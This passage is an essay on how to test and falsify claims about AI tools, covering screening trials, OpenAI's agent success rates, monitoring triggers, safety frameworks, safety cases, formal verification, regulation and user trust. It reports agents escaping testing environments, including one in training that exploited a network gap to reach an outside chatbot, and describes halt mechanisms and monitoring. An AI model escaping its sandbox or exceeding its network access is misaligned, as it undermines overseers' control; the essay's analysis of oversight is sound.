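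The trial was a non-inferiority trial, so it didn't need to show that AI reduces interval cancers. In such a trial, investigators decide beforehand how much worse a new procedure could be and still be acceptable. This limit, the non-inferiority margin, is a failure condition. Suppose double reading leads to 100 interval cancers and the investigators would tolerate up to 120 with AI. A count of 115 wouldn't be good enough, because the true figure might well be 130. The whole confidence interval has to lie below 120. If it lies partly above, the trial hasn't shown that the new procedure is acceptable, and if it lies wholly above, the results contradict that claim. The Swedish trial met its margin for interval cancers.

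A margin fixed in advance can still be too generous. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a margin of 5% for specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears. The first human reader recalled 5.5% of all women, and most of those recalled were healthy. If the 5% means percentage points, the software could have raised nearly twice as many false alarms as that reader and still passed. It recalled 6.5%. A reader who sees only the word "non-inferior" can't tell how strict the test was.

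The MASAI investigators also reported interim results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, after the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for double reading, and 1.5% of women in each group had false alarms. The investigators cautiously presented this as evidence that detection had not declined. If it had, they would have known well before the interval cancer results were available.

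The trial supports a claim about radiologists working with one software system in Swedish screening. It didn't test what happens when a hospital uses AI without a radiologist, or tells its radiologists to hurry because the software has already analyzed the images.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

Most office work has no equivalent of an interval cancer that eventually exposes a mistake, but a company can still record how often a tool finishes the jobs its staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, does this for the coding agents its researchers use, AI systems that work through programming tasks in many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For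 tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The comparison is between the same company's agents in spring and autumn. A rate that stayed near 23% would have contradicted the claim that agents were succeeding more often at delegated work. But the rise doesn't prove that the agents improved, because researchers may have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautioned.

The breakdown by kind of task shows how large that effect could be. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a team had given its agents only the second kind of work in March and had switched 39% of its requests to the first kind by October, its overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any agent improving. To rule this out, OpenAI could compare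 rates within each kind of task, or give every new version the same set of old tasks.

The breakdown is also more useful than the average to someone deciding what to delegate. It shows that the system is weakest at code for running models, where a researcher should expect to step in most of the time. It doesn't show how much time or computing each failure wastes. Code that doesn't run may waste ten minutes, while an overlooked fault in a training run could waste days of computing. So the task with the 79% success rate may be the riskier one to leave unattended.

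OpenAI is measuring its own product here, and several of its choices affect the result. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI said that an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded and that the figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 32 succeed, 38 fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 32% to 62%. The result also depends on what counts as success, since people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

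The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Setting a date made the goal easier to test, but the definition did not say how often the system had to succeed, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal.

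The figures may still be right. Only OpenAI has the records, and a company intent on advertising its agents would probably not have published the 25% figure. Developers can also check their own classifiers. Anthropic compared an AI classifier's labels for coding sessions with automatic records, and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions it had labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the agent changed some code, but not that the code worked.

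An outside assessment is more useful if the developer lets readers see the evidence. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which influenced the AI Futures Project's forecast, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR non-public data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore have a second opinion from an assessor that saw the data, but they can't reproduce its reasoning. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the assessment was not a controlled experiment, so AI may not explain all of the speed-up.

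OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Such answers may be unreliable, since programmers in one trial misjudged how AI affected even their own speed.

### Monitoring after release

A company can keep testing a tool for as long as it uses the tool, provided it has a quantity to track, a way to measure that quantity, and a change in it that would make the company stop using the tool. For the lease assistant, the quantity is the share of termination clauses missed, so each month a lawyer should read a random sample of leases, including some in which the assistant reported no clause. Complaints from staff are a poor substitute because staff can't report a missed clause they don't know about.

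The trigger has to allow for repeated testing. Suppose the assistant normally misses 4% of clauses, and the company acts if the assistant misses six or more in a monthly sample of 50. Chance alone would set off this trigger in about 1.4% of months, which gives a 16% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If an update raised the true miss rate to 10%, the trigger would have only a 38% chance of going off in any month, so the company would wait two or three months on average to find out. A higher trigger would mean fewer false alarms but a longer wait. The company could instead respond to the first alarm by reading another 200 leases, and withdraw the assistant if its miss rate was high in those too.

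The trigger should also be clear, because it is much less useful if careful people who have seen the evidence can't agree whether it has been met. Anthropic assessed the risks from AI that automates research in its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

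News about AI failures often gives a count of incidents with nothing to compare it to. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments. Eighty escapes would refute the claim that the agents never escape, and a single one might be serious enough to justify a lawsuit. But refuting a claim about how often they escape also requires knowing the number of runs. Eighty escapes would be a rate of 1% in 8,000 runs but 0.001% in 8 million. A count can also rise while the rate falls. The Rundown AI reported that agents' running time per researcher at OpenAI had grown elevenfold, so even five times as many incidents would have meant fewer per hour.

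When the number of runs is known, a count of reported incidents can provide evidence against the claim that incidents occur in fewer than 1% of runs, but it can't confirm the claim. If reported incidents already exceed 1% of runs, the claim is probably false. If they come to 0.2%, it may still be false, since other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Laws that require developers to report incidents would make the counts more complete, but readers would still need to know how often people use the systems.

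### Products that change faster than trials

One objection to testing AI products in actual use is that they change too quickly, and Epic's history supports it. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first sepsis model, and Epic replaced that model a year later. The study of the second version in four health systems came out four years after that version's release. Developers of language models replace their products even faster. Claude Fable 5.1 was in joint first place in Epoch AI's article of 26 October, and Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. By the time a four-year trial produces a reliable result, the product it tested might no longer be on sale.

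The property company could test its procedure for accepting updates as well as each version. It could keep 200 marked leases that the supplier has never seen, and install a new version only if that version misses four clauses or fewer. The claim then becomes "versions that pass this check miss fewer than 5% of clauses in use", which stays the same when the model changes and can be refuted by the monthly samples. If two or three versions pass the check and then do badly in use, the check is unreliable. The company would also have to replace the 200 leases from time to time, because the more versions it checks against the same leases, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck.

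Staged release limits the harm a faulty system can do while people test it. A new version might read the leases of one office for a month, with a lawyer checking every answer, before the other offices get it. This usually catches frequent mistakes but is likely to miss rare ones, because a fault that affects one lease in 5,000 probably won't appear in an office that handles 100 a month.

The company can also compare versions continuously by sending each new lease at random to the old version or the new one. This is in effect a small, ongoing randomised trial, and it takes little effort to run once set up. Running one version silently, as the hospitals did with the first sepsis model, is safer still, but it shows only what the model would have flagged, not how staff would have responded. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both sepsis models silently at the same time, but the hospitals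 depended on the alerts to care for patients.

These methods are good at catching errors that show up within days, but interval cancers may take a year or two to appear. For slow outcomes, people have to measure something quicker, such as the number of cancers found at screening, and assume that it changes with the outcome they care about. Only a long trial can check that assumption, so a trial can still be useful after the software it tested is out of date. A hospital can also decline to update, and if its version has passed a trial, it needs a better reason to replace it than the release of a newer one.

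## Limits and failure conditions that developers put in writing

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a short document describing its intended uses, the conditions it was tested in and the cases where it does badly. Their example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its card lists suitable uses, such as finding smiling pictures in an album, and lists judging emotions as an unsuitable one. It also gives error rates by age and sex, which show that the program too often reported smiles on older men who weren't smiling. Developers of large AI models now publish longer "system cards", which report tests of a model's abilities and safety.

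The statements on such a card differ in how a result could contradict them. "Intended for English commercial leases" sets the operating conditions but contains no prediction. "Missed 4 clauses in 200 leases" describes a past test and is false only if the testers miscounted. "May miss clauses in scanned documents" is true whether the assistant misses many or hardly any, so it protects the supplier better than it informs the buyer. "Misses the clause in about one scanned lease in five" would tell the buyer what to expect, and a lawyer with many scanned leases could test whether it is true.

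### A precise promise and a vague one

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI promises that when staff order a research job to halt, a central system called Control Room stops the model's output within 35 seconds. According to the Japanese summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the stop works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down.

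Anyone with access to the system and a stopwatch could refute the promise with one halt that took 50 seconds. A run of 300 practice halts that were all fast enough would support the weaker claim that fewer than 1% of halts are slow.

But the promise covers only the last step, not the time people spend deciding whether to stop a job. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's systems now halt a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Outsiders would learn more from a time limit for the whole sequence, from the first forbidden connection to the halt, than from the promised 35 seconds.

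The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is much looser. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Taken by itself, that commitment is compatible with almost any outcome. Even after a disaster, OpenAI could reply, perhaps correctly, that the risk had been small and the result unlucky. The framework does at least specify who decides. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

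A vaguely worded threshold can still constrain a developer that takes it seriously. OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity capability, "Critical", describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could argue for months about "many" and "well-protected". In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI still concluded that its model Astra had reached this level and needed stronger safeguards.

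Developers can also change the document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both conditions for halting development and plans to update the policy among the features that such policies share. So a developer might reach its own halting condition and then rewrite it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, just before it classified Astra. It was also tightening network access and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, so it doesn't appear to have been evading its rules. Readers can check whether a rewrite evades a condition only if the old version stays online and the developer explains what it would have required.

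### The steps of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan stress that the argument must be defensible and concern a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share such cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said it requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

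Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, show the method most clearly in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They start from a claim about the whole system. An argument breaks that claim into smaller claims that together guarantee it, and evidence supports each one. Defeaters are reasons that would undermine some part of the argument.

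Suppose the property company wants to claim that it will overlook the termination clause in fewer than 1% of its English leases under 50 pages. It adds a simple backup. Whenever the assistant reports no clause, a word search looks for terms such as "terminate" and "break", and sends the lease to a paralegal if it finds one. The argument then has three parts:

- The assistant misses the clause in fewer than 5% of leases.
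- The search flags at least 80% of the leases where the assistant missed it.
- The paralegal finds the clause in every flagged lease.

If all three are true, the company overlooks fewer than 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the clauses. If it overlooks more, at least one of the three is false, and staff know to check each of them.

In this case, four misses in 200 leases support the first part well, but leave only four leases on which to test the search. Even if the search flagged all four, one that catches exactly 80% of misses would do the same 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The company would need about 14 leases with a missed clause, all of them flagged, to support the second part at the usual 95% level. If the assistant misses 2% of clauses, the company would have to mark roughly 700 leases to find that many.

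Reviewers then aim defeaters at particular parts of the argument:

| Part of the case | Defeater | How the company could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses fewer than 5% | All the test leases came from one office | Test a random sample from every office |
| The search flags 80% of the misses | Odd wording may fool both the assistant and the search | Count flags only among leases the assistant missed |
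| The paralegal finds every flagged clause | Most flags are false alarms, so the paralegal skims | Slip in leases with known clauses and see if the paralegal finds them |

In a finished case, the company must have refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also want separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. For example, a company might be 95% confident that its system overlooks fewer than 1% of clauses, and so accept a 5% chance that this claim is wrong.

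A case can be sound and still defend the wrong claim. Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents involving modern aircraft came from flaws in the safety requirements, and none came from a failure to check that the system met them. For example, before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the people responsible for its flight-control software had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. The lease claim similarly fails to cover termination clauses that the assistant invents.

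### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had gathered documents to support their existing belief that the Nimrod was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that they had assumed this because the aircraft had flown for thirty years, and that the assumption had ruined their work.

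Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of making such cases, and say that people in AI often use them with less scepticism than they would like. As a remedy, they suggest that a company can list defeaters and also have another team write a counter-case, arguing that the system is unsafe. They also want reviewers to ask whether each piece of evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. By that test, the Nimrod's thirty years of flying would have been weak evidence of safety, since an aircraft with a rare but fatal fault might also fly for thirty years.

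This helps only if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. A team with a launch date can list ten easy objections, answer them all and produce a more impressive document. Like the lawyer who marks the leases, a company could check its reviewers by planting a few serious flaws in a draft case. It can also bring in outsiders, who have less reason to choose easy objections if they can publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside, under rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

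Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished safety argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers can't conceive of any new information that would change their verdict. The safety claim can still be falsified, because it sets a maximum accident rate and would be refuted if accidents exceeded it. Indefeasibility describes how thoroughly people have searched for objections, which depends on what they can imagine. A company should therefore write down, next to the verdict, what it would do if an unforeseen objection turned up in use.

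### What a proof leaves open

For some software, developers can prove that a program has a property instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of odd inputs to see whether any crash it.

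The proofs show that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, whereas a fuzz test that finds nothing shows this only for the inputs it tried. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁵, but the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Nobody has to trust Claude for this, because a small program called the Rocq kernel checked every proof. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a proof is stronger in principle than statistical testing because it covers all conditions, provided that people have dealt with doubts about its assumptions.

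According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test hands input to a library. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of chip, which run different machine code. A program can also satisfy the theorem by never crashing and still return the wrong answer every time.

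A proof that code is correct relies on a mathematical definition of correct behavior, and that definition may contain a mistake. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examined code from Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography. It found that the company's formal description of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, described a different function from the one in the official standard. Even a complete proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong description. The proof was also incomplete, because the developers had told the verification software to accept the relevant part without checking it, although a status page marked that part as verified.

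In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), writing for Cryspen, said he had learned to be precise about what verified code guarantees and to resist simplifying for a larger audience. The company began revising its documentation that week. "Verified" had been as vague as "reliable" in a supplier's brochure, and the remedy was to list what the developers had proved, against which specification, and under what assumptions.

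The Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind another project, a proof about software that imitates a RISC-V chip. They are that the proof checker had no errors, that the tool that turned the software into mathematics worked properly, and that the chip's official specification was translated correctly. Ordinary tests can find mistakes in assumptions like these. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer ran a fuzz test on a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the runtime, the software that the verified program ran on.

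A similar proof for the lease assistant is a long way off. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, note that formal methods can verify small neural networks but not ones as large and complex as those that matter here, which also lack a formal specification. Nobody has defined "finds the termination clause" mathematically. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend a guard, a simpler system that checks the model or steps in when it goes wrong. A car's automatic emergency brake does this for a self-driving system, and engineers can show that it works in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. The company's word search is a modest guard, and a programmer could prove that it flags every lease whose scanned text contains "terminate". Somebody would still have to read leases to find out whether every termination clause contains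 one of the search's words.

### Accuracy figures, advertising and expert evidence

The European Union's AI Act limits developers' choice of what to promise about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The instructions for these systems must state the accuracy that users can expect and how the developers measured it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy or endanger people's health, safety or basic rights. The words "can expect" turn a past score into a forecast that a customer can find wrong. The Act sets no general minimum accuracy, however, so a supplier can comply with this duty by honestly declaring a mediocre figure. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Buyers should therefore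 check which date applies before relying on them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests on general-purpose writing had found 53%. If half the texts in such a test were written by AI, random guessing would average 50%. The FTC alleged that the program's model had learned to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure may therefore have been about right for student essays, in which case Workado's fault was not stating the conditions under which it held. Workado settled, and the order requires it to have evidence for future accuracy claims.

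The rule doesn't apply to puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable customer would treat as a fact. A company needs no test results to call its product "the smartest detector on the market", so in effect the law treats such praise as impossible to check.

Courts have a stricter standard for experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court listed questions for judges to consider before a jury hears scientific evidence. They include whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether other scientists accept it. The Court quoted Popper on the first question. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the decision, wrote that he was at a loss to know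 what falsifiability meant and suspected that some judges would be too. But the Court treated testability as only one consideration among several, which avoids most of the objections philosophers have raised to using it as a definition of science.

These questions suit an AI system well, but a lawyer might offer a program's output as evidence without any expert to answer them. In August 2025 a committee of the US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. On the usual timetable for federal rules, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. Under the rule, a landlord who wanted to use the assistant's reading of 10,000 leases as evidence would need to show how often it makes mistakes on leases like those.

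### Published frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the most capable models. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

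In both states, developers write much of the standard by which others will judge them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to California's law and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Those precise thresholds define the harm to prevent, but not how well the safeguards must work, and it would be wrong to test the safeguards by waiting for people to die. "Trained attackers will get past this filter in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts" would be a failure condition that people could test before release.

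### Whether penalties reward vagueness

Suppose two suppliers sell assistants that each miss 8% of termination clauses. One advertises "fewer than 5% missed" and the other "outstanding accuracy". A regulator can prove only the first claim false, which gives suppliers a reason to be vague. The California law similarly gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break, because they can be fined for breaking them.

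This is a plausible prediction about incentives, but OpenAI's documents don't fit it neatly. The company promised to "sufficiently minimize" risks in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53, so that law can't explain the wording. It published the 35-second limit after the law took effect. Two passages from one company are weak evidence. A better test would be to count the measurable commitments in developers' frameworks before and after the law.

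Legislators can also reduce the incentive to be vague. Under the EU's rule, leaving out the accuracy figure is itself a violation, so a vague supplier is no safer than a mistaken one. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That seems right, because a supplier who found four misses in 200 leases and wrote "fewer than 5%" has behaved much better than one who made up the number, even if both are wrong. The exemption should require records of the test, or a supplier could claim good faith without having run one.

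Buyers can set failure conditions by contract without waiting for any of these laws. The property company could ask for a contract under which a lawyer checks 200 random leases and the supplier refunds the year's fee if the assistant has missed 16 or more clauses. A supplier whose assistant misses 2% would almost never have to refund the fee, while one whose assistant misses 10% would have to about 86% of the time. If a supplier advertises a 2% miss rate but refuses these terms, the company has some reason to doubt the figure even before testing the assistant.

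## Why people trust a tool they have not tested

Most people who use an AI model will never negotiate a contract like that or pay a lawyer to mark 200 leases. They try the tool, form an impression of it and carry on using it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people come to trust machines, and one of their best-known models of trust includes faith as an ordinary part of it.

### Faith in a partner and faith in a machine

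The model comes from a 1985 study of couples, in which John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna divided trust in a romantic partner into three parts. Predictability is about what the partner does, which people judge from past behaviour. Dependability is about what sort of person the partner is. Faith is confidence that the partner will still be caring in situations the couple haven't met yet. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel recalls that faith was the part most closely linked to love and happiness, but warns that the results were only preliminary because the study was small.

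Bonnie Muir, who studied how operators supervise automatic machinery, applied the same three parts to machines. In this sense, an operator has faith in a machine if they expect it to cope with conditions they have never seen it handle. Anyone who uses a lease assistant needs some of this faith, because next month's leases are new. Testing can reduce how much faith they need, but it can't remove the need entirely.

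According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, Muir and Neville Moray predicted that trust in a machine would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Their 1996 experiments, in which people ran a simulated pasteurising plant, suggested the opposite order. Lee (2020) ran further experiments and considered it still unclear how trust in unfamiliar machines grows. But the reversed order makes sense for an AI model. A new user has no record from which to predict how the model will behave, so their willingness to try it has to come from something else, such as a friend's advice or the fluency of the first answer. It's normal to begin with faith, and the user can later replace much of it with a record of the model's performance.

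The operators in the pasteurising plant responded to evidence, unlike Flew's explorer, who kept believing in an invisible gardener after every test had failed to find one. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the machinery seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's output. But the operators could see the machinery going wrong, whereas a user can't tell that the tool missed a clause without reading the lease.

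Trust also affects how people interpret what they see. Rempel and Holmes told some of 82 couples to recall a time when their partner had let them down, then asked all the couples to discuss a difficult issue. High-trust couples reacted most positively to the discussion after recalling being let down, apparently because they fitted the disappointment into a favourable view of the whole relationship. That can be reasonable in a marriage, where one bad evening may be weak evidence of a partner's motives.

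Faith is a poor basis for trusting software. Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that we can't properly trust an AI model in the way we trust a person, because a trustworthy informant has to believe what they tell us and a model doesn't believe anything. Some philosophers disagree. Either way, a model can't have a good motive for missing a clause, the way the stranger in Mitchell's parable might have one for wearing a police uniform.

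### Too much trust and too little

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A paralegal may distrust the assistant and use it anyway because the office is short of staff. Calibrated trust means reliance that rises and falls with how well the tool works. People over-rely on a tool when they use it for more than it can do, and under-rely on it when they reject help that would have been useful. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

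Trust can be about right on average and still be no use. Suppose an update raises the assistant's miss rate from 2% to 20% and the staff become only slightly more careful. Lee and See would say the staff's trust has poor resolution. It can also lack specificity, for example if the staff trust the assistant as much with bad scans in French as with clean English leases.

### Programmers who felt faster

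Experienced programmers can believe that AI is speeding up their work when it is slowing them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

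The same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. They understood their work but misjudged how AI affected their speed. One reason may be that a programmer does each task only once, so someone who finishes in 89 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 75 without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

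The programmers' belief was testable, and they helped to test it, so it would be unfair to call it religious. But dozens of hours with the tools hadn't corrected it, which makes "I use it every day, so I'd know if it didn't help" a weak argument.

The slowdown itself is less certain, because the trial was small and the programmers reported their own times. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the results, assuming that such trials differ from one another as much as trials in medicine and economics do. It puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%, so another trial that year might well have found a speed-up. The evidence that these programmers misjudged their own tasks is stronger, because the 20% saving they reported is far outside the trial's confidence interval.

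METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

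METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put some off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If such estimates are right, the trial missed the tasks where AI helps most. But the first trial gives some reason to doubt programmers' estimates, and the people most convinced that AI helps them are now the hardest to test.

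METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a way around this problem. METR gave everyone the same task, making a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two AI models. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to make the progress that people with Claude Opus 4.6 made in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back tasks. However, the pilot compares only two models on one task, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

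The slowdown was therefore measured with the tools of early 2025 and probably no longer holds. The warning about impressions is still worth heeding, since nobody seems to have repeated that part of the trial. In May, METR knew of no other study that had collected both beliefs and measured results from the same programmers. In a survey published that month, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people gave figures of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

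METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and lowered their estimates to match, though they may also have overreacted to it or done different work from the other groups. If METR is right, people can improve their calibration by reading about a test that somebody else ran.

### Help from an AI that did not exist

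The METR trials used real AI, and people disagreed about how much it helped. Agnes Kloft and colleagues (2024) used a fake one instead. They had people identify letters on a screen, once alone and once supposedly with an AI that adapted the display. They told some participants that the AI would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it. Participants expected to do well with the AI either way. They also did slightly better when they thought they were using it, apparently because they took in more information before answering, though the difference was uncertain.

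People had some reason to keep expecting help from the system after hearing that it would hinder them, even if this looks like faith. They had used software that mostly worked for years, and the warning was one sentence from a stranger, with no results to support it. The experiment is more useful as a warning to testers than as evidence of faith. If people work more carefully because they think an AI is helping, a company that compares their work before and after it installs a product will attribute the effect of their extra care to the product.

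A tool that really helps people can also make them overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use an AI model to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately, so technical knowledge may not protect people from this mistake.

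*Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, by Eunhae Lee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closest to testing the comparison with superstition. They gave 238 people made-up predictions about their own behaviour and said the predictions came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People who found the AI's predictions convincing also tended to find the astrological ones convincing. Those with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI's predictions as more valid and useful.

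This is good evidence that some people believe an AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, since there was no accuracy to detect. It doesn't show that most people who trust AI also trust astrology. Participants who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the personality test's, which may partly be because some people readily accept any description of themselves. The participants also had no record of earlier predictions to check, whereas a paralegal who sees the assistant find clause after clause has at least some evidence of its accuracy.

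### Doctors with wrong advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) examined how bad AI advice affects expert users. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with suggestions from an AI model. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

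If the bad advice lowered accuracy only on the three faulty cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. The doctors evidently rejected a lot of the bad advice, because a group that accepted all of it would have scored only about 42%. The comparison group received correct AI suggestions, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI.

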